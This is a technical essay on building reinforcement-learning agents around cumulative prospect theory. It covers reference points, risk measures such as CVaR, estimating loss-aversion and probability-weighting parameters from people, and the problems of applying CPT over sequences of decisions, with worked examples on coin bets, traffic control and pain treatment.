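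The CPT preference for the safe bet in this example depends on loss aversion. Brihaye and colleagues credit both loss aversion and probability weighting, and they present the example as one that expected utility cannot explain. Without probability weighting, the calculation becomes ordinary expected utility, and the safe bet still wins by 13.26 to 11.87. Without loss aversion ($\lambda = 1$), the risky bet wins by 11.60 to 11.07, but any $\lambda$ above about 1.3 is enough to make the safe bet win. A single preference for the safer of two bets can't refute expected utility the way a pair of choices like Allais's can.

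### Moving the reference point

Suppose the finder thinks of the €5 fee as money she has already spent. Her reference point is then −5, so every outcome is €5 higher relative to it, and losing the risky bet doesn't feel like a loss. Or suppose she has been counting on the €20 since she picked up the coupon. The bets are the same in all three rows below.

| Reference point | Safe bet | Risky bet | Better by CPT value |
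|---|---|---|---|
| −€5 (fee already written off) | 14.33 | 14.59 | Risky |
| €0 (money she had before) | 11.07 | 9.45 | Safe |
| €20 (safe prize already counted on) | −3.50 | −8.41 | Safe |

The values are comparable only within a row. The first row reverses the decision because nothing in it counts as a loss, so loss aversion doesn't apply. The risky bet ranks higher only once she has written off a little over €4.60 of the fee.

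People do react to such shifts. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what prize would make an even chance of losing $50 or winning that prize as attractive as an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. The typical answer was $112, so students wanted $62 more in possible gain to accept $30 more in possible loss. When the experimenters added $70 to every fixed amount, which turned all the losses into gains, students wanted only $29 more on the larger prize to accept $30 less on the smaller one.

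CPT takes the reference point as given. Tversky and Kahneman say that people set it at an earlier stage, when they frame the problem, and that no formal theory of that stage exists. The builder therefore has to choose the reference point, and each candidate has a drawback.

The traditional reference point is the status quo. It suits a one-off bet, where the finder's money before playing is known. It suits a commute less well, because a commuter has no obvious starting point. If the builder uses an empty road as the reference point, every delay is a loss. Loss aversion then multiplies every policy's score by 2.25, which doesn't change their ranking, so the ranking depends largely on the bend in the loss curve. Offered a steady ten-minute delay or an even chance of no delay and a 20-minute one, a CPT agent scores the steady delay at −17.07 and the gamble at −14.26, so it chooses the gamble.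 If the reference point is a ten-minute delay, the steady delay scores 0 and the gamble −4.56, so the agent chooses the steady delay. Few commuters would expect their preference between the two to depend on the builder's choice of reference point.

The expected journey time is a better reference point for the commuter. She sets her alarm by it, so a longer trip feels like a loss. But the reference point has to be one fixed number for all policies. If each policy were measured against its own average, a certain gain of €5 and a certain gain of €20 would both score zero, and CPT would no longer satisfy dominance, which cumulative weighting had ensured. The builder therefore has to find out what people expect before the agent changes those expectations.

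The performance of an existing system, like the pre-timed signals in the traffic example, gives the builder a number of this kind. The builder can measure it before training starts, and it fits the city's decision about whether to replace its current lights. However, it becomes outdated. After a year with the new controller, drivers will be used to the new delays, and a trip that the software still counts as a gain may annoy everyone on the road. If the old system is very bad, the number is a problem from the first day, because nearly every outcome beats it and loss aversion again has little effect.

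For a shared system, existing performance seems the most defensible reference point, mainly because someone can check it. For an agent that serves one person, such as the pain-treatment assistant that Lepel and Barakat describe, that person's own baseline is the better choice. In both cases the builder should recompute how a few candidate policies rank under other plausible reference points. If the ranking changes, the agent's behaviour depends on a number that the theory doesn't supply.

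### Ordinary risk measures as special cases

Engineers who want a cautious agent usually use simpler objectives, two of which come from finance. The value at risk at level $a$ is the highest return within the worst fraction $a$ of runs. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return within that fraction. (Financial firms usually report both as losses, with the sign reversed.) For the driver who loses eight minutes on nine mornings out of ten and 28 on the tenth, the value at risk at 20% is −8 and the CVaR is −18. The jam has no effect on the value at risk but has half the weight in the CVaR.

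Prashanth and colleagues point out that the CPT formula contains such measures, and Lepel and Barakat list the settings that recover them. In the notation used here they are:

| Objective | Utility | $w^+(p)$ | $w^-(p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Straight line | $p$ | $p$ |
| Expected utility | Any increasing curve | $p$ | $p$ |
| Value at risk | Straight line | 1 if $p > 1-a$, otherwise 0 | 1 if $p \ge a$, otherwise 0 |
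| CVaR | Straight line | $\max(0,\ 1-(1-p)/a)$ | $\min(p/a,\ 1)$ |

"Straight line" means the same slope for gains and losses, so the reference point only subtracts a constant from every score and can't affect the ranking. Value at risk is strictly a limiting case, because its weights jump from 0 to 1 and CPT is usually defined with continuous weights. The CVaR weights are continuous with a corner, although Lepel and Barakat describe them as discontinuous too.

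Both risk measures link the two weighting functions by the rule $w^+(p) = 1 - w^-(1-p)$, so an outcome's weight depends on its rank, not on whether it is a gain or a loss. Under that rule, someone who gives a 50% chance of a gain a weight below 0.5 must give a 50% chance of a loss a weight above 0.5. All 25 students in Tversky and Kahneman's study gave both a weight below 0.5. CPT can describe this pattern, which no choice of $a$ can reproduce.

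CVaR at a low level measures only the bad tail, so an agent trained on it is always cautious, whereas a CPT agent gives extra weight to both tails and takes risks when it is below its reference point. Lepel and Barakat expect a risk-averse treatment assistant to avoid opioids in most cases. They argue that a CPT assistant would prescribe opioids when the patient's pain is far above her reference level, and shift away from them as the risk of dependency grows.

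A patient in severe pain may want an agent that gambles to escape a loss or gives too much weight to unlikely gains. For a builder who only wants fewer terrible outcomes, CVaR adds caution without these behaviours. It also has just one parameter, which a city council could understand, while CPT needs a reference point and five curve parameters.

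## Fitting the model to people

A reviewer of the ICML paper by Prashanth and colleagues asked whether the learning program is given CPT's parameters in advance and, if so, what justifies any particular values. Roughly in order of increasing effort, a builder can copy published figures, survey the people the agent will serve, question each user in detail, or infer the parameters from users' behaviour.

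### Published averages

The easiest option is to copy the 1992 medians, as Lepel and Barakat do in their running example. But nobody can now find out how much the 25 students behind those medians differed. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* that Tversky and Kahneman gave no measure of spread for loss aversion. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* that the 1992 data no longer exist in usable form.

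Later research mostly gives a lower figure for loss aversion than 2.25, but how much lower depends on which studies are included. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and put the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. This narrow range is for the average across the literature and doesn't show how much individual people vary.

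The glossary entry *Loss aversion*, by The Behavioral Scientist, collects the challenges to this figure. Correcting for publication bias lowers it to about 1.74. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart refitted prospect theory to individual choices from 19 datasets and got 1.31. In 12 of the 19, they couldn't rule out 1, the value for no loss aversion. Yechiam and Zeif (2025) reanalysed part of the literature and found about 1.07 in the experiments that offered gains and losses of equal size in no particular order.

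These differences are big enough to change decisions. In the coupon example, with all other parameters at their 1992 values, an agent with the average from Brown and colleagues takes the safe bet, and an agent with Yechiam and Zeif's figure takes the risky one. Walasek's 1.31 is almost exactly the value at which the agent switches from one bet to the other.

For the other parameters, Imai and colleagues combined 812 estimates from 166 papers. The average exponent for gains is 0.67, well below the 1992 estimate of 0.88. With an exponent of 0.88, a gain ten times as large has 7.6 times the utility, and with 0.67 it has only 4.7 times. The most dependable finding is the shape of the weighting curve. They estimate a 99.2% chance that a new study would find a curve too flat in the middle. The degree of flatness varies between studies, and the study features they recorded, such as country, participants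 and payments, explain only about a fifth of the variation in the weighting parameters. The best predictor of a study's results was how it asked its questions, which shouldn't matter according to prospect theory.

So the literature supports the general shape of the weighting curve much better than it supports any particular number.

### Surveying the people concerned

Eighty per cent of the estimates that Imai and colleagues collected came from university populations, and students may not represent other people well. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. Sixty per cent accepted the bet, which loses money on average, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists and other experts had predicted about 30% for both groups.

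The Americans in the sample weren't keen on gambling in general, and only 39% preferred a 50% chance of $15 to a sure $5.90. From three surveys of 3,000 people in total, Chapman and colleagues estimate that about half of US adults are "loss tolerant", with a $\lambda$ below 1. If that is right, an agent that uses a $\lambda$ of 2.25 for everyone gets the direction of the effect wrong for about half its users.

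According to the Behavioral Scientist, however, Mrkva and colleagues (2020) found a median $\lambda$ of 2 in each of four large surveys of US households. The choice of questions may partly explain the conflict. Chapman and colleagues point out that one earlier survey of a general population used 56 gambles, none of which lost money on average, so it could not identify loss-tolerant people. Their own study has a different weakness, because participants paid their losses out of points they had received at the start and might have ignored those losses. Chapman and colleagues checked for this and found that a model in which people ignore such losses fitted the choices very badly. All of these results concern losses of a few dollars, and someone who doesn't mind losing $12 may feel quite differently about losing a job.

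Rieger, Wang and Hens (2017), in *Estimating cumulative prospect theory parameters from an international survey*, put the same questions to people in 53 countries. The fitted parameters differed significantly between countries, partly in line with economic and cultural differences, and probability weighting also differed between men and women. A city that wants to use CPT in its traffic-light control would do better to survey its own drivers than to use estimates from Stanford or Pittsburgh.

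Such a survey can be short. Chapman and colleagues used a method that takes 10 or 20 questions per person, because a program uses the earlier answers to pick the most informative question to ask next.

### From answers to parameters

An agent that serves one person can have parameters of its own. The usual questions ask for certainty equivalents, the sure sums that a person finds exactly as good as a given gamble. Suppose an investor values an even chance of €100 or nothing at €40. With CPT's power curve for utility,

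$$w(0.5)\times 100^{\alpha} = 40^{\alpha}, \quad\text{so}\quad w(0.5) = 0.4^{\alpha}.$$

One answer can't determine two unknowns. If $\alpha$ is 1, she gives the even chance a weight of 40%. If $\alpha$ is 0.76, she gives it a weight of 50%, and all her caution comes from the curvature of her utility function. Asking about €1,000 instead doesn't help, because the model predicts €400 in both cases. For any gamble with a single prize, the certainty equivalent is the prize times $w(p)^{1/\alpha}$, so a change in one curve can always offset a change in the other.

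The builder needs a gamble whose worse outcome isn't zero. Suppose the investor values an even chance of €100 or €50 at $c$. The better outcome gets the weight $w(0.5)$ and the worse one gets the rest:

$$w(0.5)\times 100^{\alpha} + \left(1 - w(0.5)\right)\times 50^{\alpha} = c^{\alpha}.$$

Putting in $0.4^{\alpha}$ for the weight leaves

$$40^{\alpha} + 50^{\alpha} - 20^{\alpha} = c^{\alpha},$$

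which has only $\alpha$ left to find. Three possible answers give:

| Her value for the second gamble | $\alpha$ | Weight on an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| €70 | 1.00 | 40% |
| €72 | 0.87 | 45% |
| €75 | 0.70 | 53% |

Fitting the model to an answer of €70 implies that she values each extra euro equally and distrusts the odds, while an answer of €75 implies that she is slightly optimistic about the odds and soon stops caring about extra money. Few people could say with confidence which of the two sums was their own answer.

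Suppose she says €72. In Tversky and Kahneman's formula, an even chance has the weight $2^{-(\gamma + 1/\gamma - 1)}$, so 45% gives a $\gamma$ of 0.68. (An answer of €75 would have no solution, because this formula never gives an even chance a weight above 50%.)

Loss aversion takes one more question. Say she would accept an even chance of losing €50 only if the other side of the bet paid at least €100. At that point the bet is worth zero to her, and the formula that Brown and colleagues use becomes

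$$\lambda = \frac{w^+(0.5)}{w^-(0.5)}\times\left(\frac{100}{50}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.87$ and equal weights for gains and losses, $\lambda$ is 1.83. With the 1992 weights it is 1.69, and with a straight utility curve and equal weights it is 2. A builder should therefore use a published $\lambda$ only with the curves fitted alongside it.

In practice the builder would ask many more questions and choose the parameters that make the whole set of answers most likely. Some of the questions should be about rare events, because the investor's $\gamma$ of 0.68 implies that she treats a 1% chance as 4.1%, but she has not been asked about any probability below 50%.

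Parameters fitted this way are fairly stable over short periods. In *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023) had 49 people choose between gambles and sure amounts in two sessions two weeks apart. On a conventional scale, reliability was "good" for risk aversion and "excellent" for loss aversion. A person's parameters from the first session also predicted that person's choices in the second better than other people's parameters did. Lepel and Barakat cite this study as one possible source of CPT's curves for a builder. But every gamble was at even odds, so the study can't show whether probability weighting is stable, and its measure of risk aversion mixes the two curves, as the investor's first answer did.

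Estimates of loss aversion are less stable over longer periods. Chapman and colleagues repeated their 10-question version after six months and found a correlation of 0.38 between people's first and second estimates. Of the people who were loss tolerant the first time, 71% were loss tolerant again, whereas guessing would have been right about half the time. An agent that manages someone's savings for twenty years therefore shouldn't rely on answers from a single session.

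### Stated odds and experienced odds

Nearly all these figures come from people who read the odds before choosing, but commuters learn how often the ring road jams by driving on it, and experience can reverse the usual weighting. Given the choice between losing 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, people who have only read the description tend to take the sure loss. When they repeat the choice and see the results, they come to favour the gamble within about five rounds.

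*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read the odds with people who had to find them out by sampling the options. Those who read the odds chose as if they gave rare events too much weight, in line with prospect theory, while those who sampled chose as if they gave them too little. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

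Part of the explanation is that people can hardly give much weight to an event they have never experienced. If gridlock occurs on 1% of mornings, 82% of commuters will get through a month of 20 working days without seeing it, and about 10% will get through a working year of 230 days. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error of this kind accounts for the gap. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error.

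Experience can also correct people's usual insensitivity to probabilities without reversing it. Imai and colleagues describe an experiment by Oprea and Vieider in which people got the full description of a gamble and also saw samples from it. The insensitivity disappeared, even though the samples added no information.

A builder should therefore ask whether the agent's users learn about risks from experience or from descriptions. The people a traffic-light controller serves learn from experience, so the 1992 weights probably distort probabilities in the wrong direction for them. A route planner that displays "10% chance of a 20-minute delay" gives its users a description, so the same weights are a reasonable first guess. The patient with chronic pain learns in both ways, because she reads about the risk of dependency in a leaflet and feels the relief every day.

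For the commuters, it would be odd to replace the standard curve with one that underweights rare jams. If they give little weight to gridlock because they haven't experienced it yet, they lack information that the controller has from thousands of simulated mornings. Using the probabilities without any weighting seems the better default, and the builder can keep the reference point and loss aversion if a survey supports them.

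### Inferring risk attitudes from behaviour

Disliking an outcome and exaggerating its probability can lead a user to the same choice. A builder who watches what users do instead of asking them questions may therefore be unable to tell the two apart.

Suppose a pedestrian would accept a delivery robot arriving up to ten seconds late to avoid a 2% risk of it bumping into her. If she treats the 2% as 2%, a collision is as bad to her as a 500-second delay. If she follows the 1992 probability weights for losses, she treats it as 6.2%, and with linear utility a collision is only as bad as a 160-second delay. Both accounts fit her choice, but they make different predictions when the risk is 20%. She would accept a delay of up to 100 seconds under the first account and about 41 seconds under the second.

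Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tried to learn the reward and the risk attitude together. Their simulated robot moves among simulated pedestrians and has seven possible actions, such as slowing down or turning left. For every action in every scene they ran 50 simulations and recorded five features: the robot's clearance from people, how far it made them deviate, its progress, the smoothness of its path and the number of collisions. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the learner doesn't know the weights. It sees only which of two actions a user prefers. The probability of preferring A to B is

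$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\beta\,[V(A) - V(B)]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets how consistently the user picks the better action. (This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to learn from comparisons.) One learner took $V$ to be the average reward. The other took it to be the CPT value, and fitted the five feature weights and the CPT parameters at the same time by maximising the likelihood of the observed preferences.

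Tung and colleagues measured each learner's regret, the value lost, measured by the user's true model, when the learned model picks the action in a new scene. They simulated two CPT users, one with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters and one with stronger biases, including a $\lambda$ of 3. For both, the CPT learner's regret fell steadily with more comparisons, while the simpler learner's stayed higher. When the simulated user maximised the average, the simpler learner did better because it had fewer parameters to estimate.

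This is encouraging, but the test was easy. There were no human participants, and the CPT learner started with the right family of formulas. The rival learner had a straight utility curve, so it couldn't represent even ordinary risk aversion, and its failure doesn't show that a model of people needs probability weights. We also learn little about very rare events from this design. With 50 simulations per action, the smallest nonzero probability it can register is 2%, and a collision with a true chance of one in a thousand would be missing from 95% of such samples. The simulated users are also slightly odd, because Tung and colleagues put the 1992 value of 0.61 into Prelec's formula, where it exaggerates small chances more than in the 1992 formula.

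Ratliff and Mazumdar (2019), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, infer a person's preferences from whole sequences of actions instead of comparisons. They assume the person is a reinforcement learner who applies a prospect-theory utility curve to each surprise, the gap between what she expected and what she got. Their algorithm adjusts the curve to make the observed actions as likely as possible. They tested it on a simulated grid where the agent heads for a square worth +1 and avoids squares worth −1, and each move has a 7% chance of going astray. From 1,000 recorded runs per agent, the algorithm recovered five types of behaviour, from risk-seeking to strongly loss averse. The action probabilities of the learned and true policies typically differed by one to two percentage points, and by just under five in the worst case.

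In a second test, Ratliff and Mazumdar generated data with the standard curve and fitted both that curve and a smoothed version of it. The two matched the behaviour equally well. Because the curves have nearly the same shape, either can be used to predict the agent, but a good fit is not strong evidence about its psychology. Fitting was also much easier because the algorithm was given the rewards, the reference point and how consistently the agent chose, and had no probability weights to estimate.

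Without that help, there is an ambiguity that more data won't resolve. The reward affects a person's choices only through its utility, so if the reward can be any function of the outcome, a bend in the utility curve is indistinguishable from a bend in the reward. Tung and colleagues can separate the two only because they assume that the reward is a weighted sum. Probability weights are easier to isolate because the builder can hold the outcomes fixed and vary the odds, but this requires knowing what odds the person has in mind. A driver who avoids the ring road may hate jams, may give a 5% chance of one too much weight, or may believe that the chance is 20%. Asking her how often she thinks the road jams would take little effort and settle part of this, so a few direct questions are worth adding even to a large record of behaviour.

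The distinction matters when the agent changes the odds, such as from 2% to 20%, or when a developer wants to keep the user's tastes but remove her probability weighting. It is unnecessary for an agent that only repeats familiar trade-offs.

### Predictors trained on choices

A builder can also train a general-purpose model to predict what people choose, instead of writing a formula. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected online choices on almost 10,000 pairs of gambles. They used neural networks to find the best possible utility and weighting curves for prospect theory, and compared the result with a network that could use any feature of both gambles. With enough data, the unrestricted network predicted people's choices clearly better.

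Its advantage came from using context, because how people value a gamble depends on what else is on offer. Peterson and colleagues recovered most of the gain with a more readable model, in which a network mixes two utility curves and two weighting curves according to the pair of gambles. Context dependence makes such models harder to use in reinforcement learning, however accurate they are. CPT values each policy independently of the alternatives, so the agent can maximise that value. A context-dependent model can rate policy A differently depending on whether the alternative is B or C, so the builder has to choose what to compare policies against before the agent has anything to maximise.

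*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) presents Centaur, a model that covers far more than gambles. Binz and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion parameters on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contain over ten million choices by more than 60,000 people. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the specialised psychological models in nearly every experiment. It also kept some of its accuracy when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure.

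Predicting new people's choices in familiar experiments doesn't test a model on anything like the returns of a trained policy, which can have thousands of possible values and probabilities far below any that the participants saw. Even a modest change of setting can make predictions worse. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, found that networks trained on Peterson's online data transferred poorly to laboratory choices between similar gambles. They traced much of the difference to greater noise in the online answers, which the networks had learned.

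CPT will also be wrong in unfamiliar situations, but a builder can predict what it will do in them. It always satisfies dominance, and anyone can compute the weight it gives a one-in-a-million event and object to it. If a council thinks a $\lambda$ of 2.25 is too high for its drivers, it can change the number. Centaur has no such number to change or separate weighting curve to remove.

A trained predictor is the better tool for forecasting what people will do in situations like those in the data. CPT with parameters estimated from the agent's own users looks safer as the agent's objective, and the builder can use the predictor as a check. If they disagree about which of two policies people would prefer, the builder should ask people.

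## Applying the model to a sequence of decisions

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) puts a value on one gamble with one result. A traffic controller or an investment agent makes hundreds of decisions in a run, so its builder has to choose what counts as the gamble. The whole-return objective treats the entire run as a single gamble over its total reward. The nested objective applies the model again at every step, to the reward from that step plus the value of whatever may follow. For a run of $T$ steps with rewards $r_0, r_1, \dots$, the two are

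$$\text{whole return:}\quad \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{C}\left(r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{T-1}\right)$$

$$\text{nested:}\quad V_t(s) = \max_{a}\ \mathbb{C}\left(r_t + V_{t+1}(s')\right), \qquad V_T = 0,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $a$ an action, $s$ the current state and $s'$ the next one.

### Two bets on a coin

Suppose an agent may bet up to twice on a fair coin, and each bet either wins €200 or loses €100. With the 1992 medians and the starting money as the reference point, its possible plans score as follows:

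| Plan | Possible totals | Average | Whole-return score | Nested score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bets | €0 | €0 | 0 | 0 |
| One bet | €200 (50%), −€100 (50%) | €50 | −14.2 | −14.2 |
| Both bets | €400 (25%), €100 (50%), −€200 (25%) | €100 | 2.7 | −20.0 |
| Second bet only after a win | €400 (25%), €100 (25%), −€100 (50%) | €75 | 5.4 | −15.8 |
| Second bet only after a loss | €200 (50%), €100 (25%), −€200 (25%) | €75 | −16.9 | −18.4 |

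An agent that maximises the average takes both bets. With the whole-return objective, the best of these plans is to bet once, then bet again only after a win. With the nested objective, the agent doesn't bet at all.

A single bet is unattractive because of loss aversion. Two bets together are less so, because the chance of ending up with a loss falls from 50% to 25%. The nested calculation misses this because it values the second bet separately, before combining it with the first. (A CPT value isn't in euros, so the calculation first converts the second bet's −14.2 into the sure loss with the same value, €8.14.)

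Prashanth and colleagues apply CPT to the whole return, as do Lepel and Barakat. The nested form is older in this literature and comes from Lin's 2013 doctoral thesis, *Stochastic Systems with Cumulative Prospect Theory*.

### What the Bellman equation needs

With two actions and 20 steps, there are more than a million possible sequences of actions. Standard reinforcement learning avoids comparing them all by using the Bellman equation,

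$$V_t(s) = \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + V_{t+1}(s')\right].$$

A state's value is the highest available average of the next reward plus the next state's value. The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards, so it needs only one choice for each state at each step. It relies on the principle, paraphrased from Lin's summary, that a policy that is best for a whole period is still best from any point the agent reaches by following it.

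When an agent maximises its average total reward, the reward it has already collected adds the same amount to every option, so it can't change which option is best. The overall average is also the average of the averages calculated at later steps, so the agent can calculate it in stages.

CPT has neither property. Its utility curves make past reward matter, so an agent that has already lost €100 values the next bet differently from one that has just started. Its probability weights also don't multiply across stages. Two wins in a row have a probability of 25%, which gets a weight of 0.29, but weighting each 50% chance separately gives 0.42 × 0.42, or 0.18. The whole-return objective therefore has no Bellman equation on the original states, whereas the nested objective is defined by one, with the CPT value in place of the average.

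### Plans that look wrong halfway

In the coin example, the best plan in the table is to stop after a loss. Suppose the agent has just lost €100 and reconsiders, with its reference point still at the money it started with. Stopping scores −129.5 and betting again scores −84.0, because another bet might get it out of the loss. After a win it would also bet again, since betting scores 115.3 and stopping scores 105.9. An agent that reconsiders after the first bet therefore always takes both bets, even though that plan scored only 2.7 at the start.

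Moving the reference point to the agent's current money doesn't help. The second bet then scores −14.2 whatever happened in the first, so the agent always stops after one bet, which it originally judged worse than making none.

This problem is called time inconsistency. It matters less for software than for a gambler, because a program can carry out its original plan. But the people it serves may change their minds. A patient might agree to give up a risky drug if the first course fails, and then, in worse pain, want a second course. CPT can be used to describe both judgements, but not to choose between them. Holding her to her first judgement seems defensible only if she knew she was likely to change her mind when she asked for the rule.

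The nested objective avoids the conflict. Lin calls a way of valuing rewards time-consistent if it meets this condition: when two reward streams are identical up to some date, and the first is worth at least as much as the second from that date on, the first is also worth at least as much from the beginning.

### What nesting does to small risks

The drawback of this consistency is that the distortions accumulate. Suppose a driver passes 20 junctions, each with a 1% chance of a gridlock that ruins the trip. The chance of gridlock during the trip is 18%. Applying the 1992 curve for losses once, to the whole trip, gives this chance a weight of 24%. Applying the curve at every junction raises each 1% to 4%, for a combined weight of 55%.

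The result also depends on how finely the programmer divides time. With 40 steps and a 0.5% chance at each, the total risk is still 18%, but the nested weight rises to 64%, even though nothing about the driver has changed. A builder who uses the nested form should therefore match the steps to the moments when people learn something, not to the software's update rate.

Lin showed when dynamic programming, the backward calculation, works for measures like CPT. Earlier methods for risk-sensitive control assumed several properties that fail under probability weighting. Lin keeps only two assumptions: more reward never lowers the value, and multiplying every reward by some number multiplies the value by the same number. Lin's thesis lists CPT as an example that meets both, but with the 1992 exponent of 0.88 it fails the second, because doubling every reward multiplies the value by only 1.84. CPT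 does meet the second if its utility function is a straight line for gains and a steeper one for losses.

### Other step-by-step versions

Two later papers also apply a human model at each step, but in ways that leave out part of CPT.

*Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2021) minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. It first defines the value of an action as the CPT value of its immediate cost, plus the discounted average value of what comes next. It then applies CPT to the sum of the immediate cost and the average future value. The paper treats the two definitions as equivalent, but they aren't, because adding a fixed amount to a gamble doesn't generally add that amount to its CPT value. The paper notes this itself when it lists the properties CPT lacks.

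Both definitions apply probability weights only to randomness in the immediate cost and take an ordinary average over the next state. If the road network has a 1% chance of entering a gridlock state, an agent that follows these equations counts that chance as 1%, whereas one using Lin's nested form would count it as 4%. Leaving the probability unweighted may be better for the commuters, who learn about jams from experience, but a builder who chose CPT for its weights wouldn't expect it.

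*Prospect-theoretic Q-learning* (Borkar and Chandak, 2021) modifies Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state. The modified version passes the estimated future reward through an S-shaped curve before adding it to the immediate reward, and it uses no probability weights. The curve shrinks estimates below a reference point and enlarges those above it.

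If the curve is steep, the same environment can have more than one consistent set of values. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step forever and multiplies the perceived future by a discount factor of 0.9. If the curve turns a future worth 1.5 into about 0.56, the state is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.56, or about 1.5, so 1.5 is a consistent value. If the same curve turns a future worth 9 into about 8.9, then 9 is also consistent. Borkar and Chandak prove that their method settles instead of cycling, but the values it reaches can depend on the initial estimates. An agent that starts with low estimates may therefore keep them, even if its circumstances are the same as those of an agent with high estimates.

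### Why the best policy may toss a coin

An agent that maximises expected return never needs to choose at random. Choosing randomly between two actions gives an average somewhere between their two averages, so one of the actions alone does at least as well. The same is true of expected utility. Lepel and Barakat use a single decision to prove that random choice can be necessary under probability weighting.

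Action A pays 1 for certain. Action B pays 1.5 or nothing, with equal chances. The utility curve is a straight line, and the weighting function rises steeply at first and then more slowly:

$$w(p) = \begin{cases} 5p & \text{if } p \le 0.1 \\ 0.5 + \tfrac{5}{9}(p - 0.1) & \text{if } p > 0.1. \end{cases}$$

Always choosing A scores 1. Always choosing B scores 1.5 × $w(0.5)$, or 1.08. Now suppose the policy chooses B 20% of the time. The agent gets 1.5 with probability 10%, 1 with probability 80% and nothing with probability 10%, so the CPT value is

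$$1.5 \times w(0.1) + 1 \times \left[w(0.9) - w(0.1)\right] = 0.75 + 0.44 = 1.19.$$

This beats both fixed choices, although the average reward is only 0.95, compared with 1 for always choosing A. The big prize is now rare enough to fall on the steep part of the curve, where a 10% chance counts as 50%. The equally small chance of getting nothing takes away less than 6% of the weight.

The weighting function in this proof is extreme, but Brihaye and colleagues find the same effect with the 1992 curves. Their agent has about an 83% chance of reaching a choice between a certain 2 and a gamble that pays 5 one time in ten and 1 otherwise. Either choice alone scores about 1.17, while taking the gamble 30% of the time scores 1.25. The effect also occurs with the two coin bets, where the best plan in the table scores 5.4, but tossing a separate coin to decide whether to follow that plan or make no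 bets scores 7.3.

Random policies have their own form of time inconsistency. In Lepel and Barakat's example, the random draw selects A four times out of five, but once it has selected A, B would score higher. This hardly matters for traffic lights, since drivers experience the policy over many mornings and never see the draw. A medical assistant that chose a patient's treatment at random because randomizing had a higher CPT value would be much harder to defend. In that case, the builder can restrict the agent to deterministic policies and accept a lower score.

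### Remembering the reward so far

Under the best plan in the coin table, what the agent does after the first bet depends on whether it won. A policy based only on the number of bets left can't follow this plan. In general, a whole-return agent may need to keep track of how much it has already collected.

Maximising expected utility also requires such memory, except with certain utility curves. Exponential curves are one exception, because past reward rescales the utility of every option by the same factor. Lepel and Barakat show that with probability weighting, memory can be needed even when the utility curve is exponential. In their example, which uses such a curve and the same weighting function as before, the first step pays 1 or nothing with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a certain 1 and an even chance of 2 or nothing. The best policy without memory gambles 40% of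 the time and scores 0.616. An agent that remembers the first reward can score slightly higher, 0.625, by gambling 40% of the time after receiving 1 and never after receiving nothing.

Lepel and Barakat prove that the agent needs to remember only the current state, the time and the total reward so far, provided each reward depends only on the state and the action. Suppose two drivers reach the same junction at the same time, each having lost five minutes, one at the first light and the other at the third. If they then face the same delays, their totals will be equal. If a policy treats the two drivers differently, the builder can replace it with one that treats them alike by mixing the two treatments in proportion to how often each history occurs. The distribution of total delay stays the same, and so does its CPT value.

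Adding the running total to the state makes the problem bigger. If the total can take 500 values, a table for 1,000 states grows to 500,000 entries at each time step. But the expanded state again contains everything relevant to the agent's next choice.

This is consistent with Brihaye and colleagues' proof that random policies without memory are sufficient, because in their model the final state determines a run's entire reward, so there is no running total to remember. To model step-by-step rewards this way, one has to build the total into the states. They do this for two bets, where each result of the first bet leads to its own state.

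### Computing the best policy exactly

Brihaye and colleagues compute the CPT value of a fixed policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Their algorithm finds the probability of each final reward and puts these probabilities into the CPT formula.

Finding the best policy is harder. The algorithm first describes the set of all outcome probabilities that policies can achieve. This set has flat sides and corners, so a computer can store it compactly. The algorithm then divides the space of probabilities into small cells and evaluates one point in each cell that the set touches. This brute-force search is necessary because the CPT value can have many local maxima.

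The computation grows polynomially with the number of states but exponentially with the number of distinct outcomes. If the algorithm cuts each probability into 100 intervals, four outcomes give 100 million cells and ten give $10^{20}$. The algorithm may be manageable for a bet with few outcomes, but not for a traffic controller whose total delay can take thousands of values. Brihaye and colleagues prove only an upper limit on the problem's difficulty, so a much faster exact method might exist. They leave implementing their algorithm to future work.

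Cubuktepe and Topcu (2018), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Measures*, give up the guarantee of finding the best policy in order to gain speed. They use a nested CPT measure and approximate the weighting function as the difference between two bowl-shaped curves, a form that existing optimisation methods handle efficiently. The resulting policy is locally optimal, meaning that no small change improves it, but a very different policy might be better. Their method can also impose logical requirements, such as that a robot must reach its destination without entering a forbidden area.

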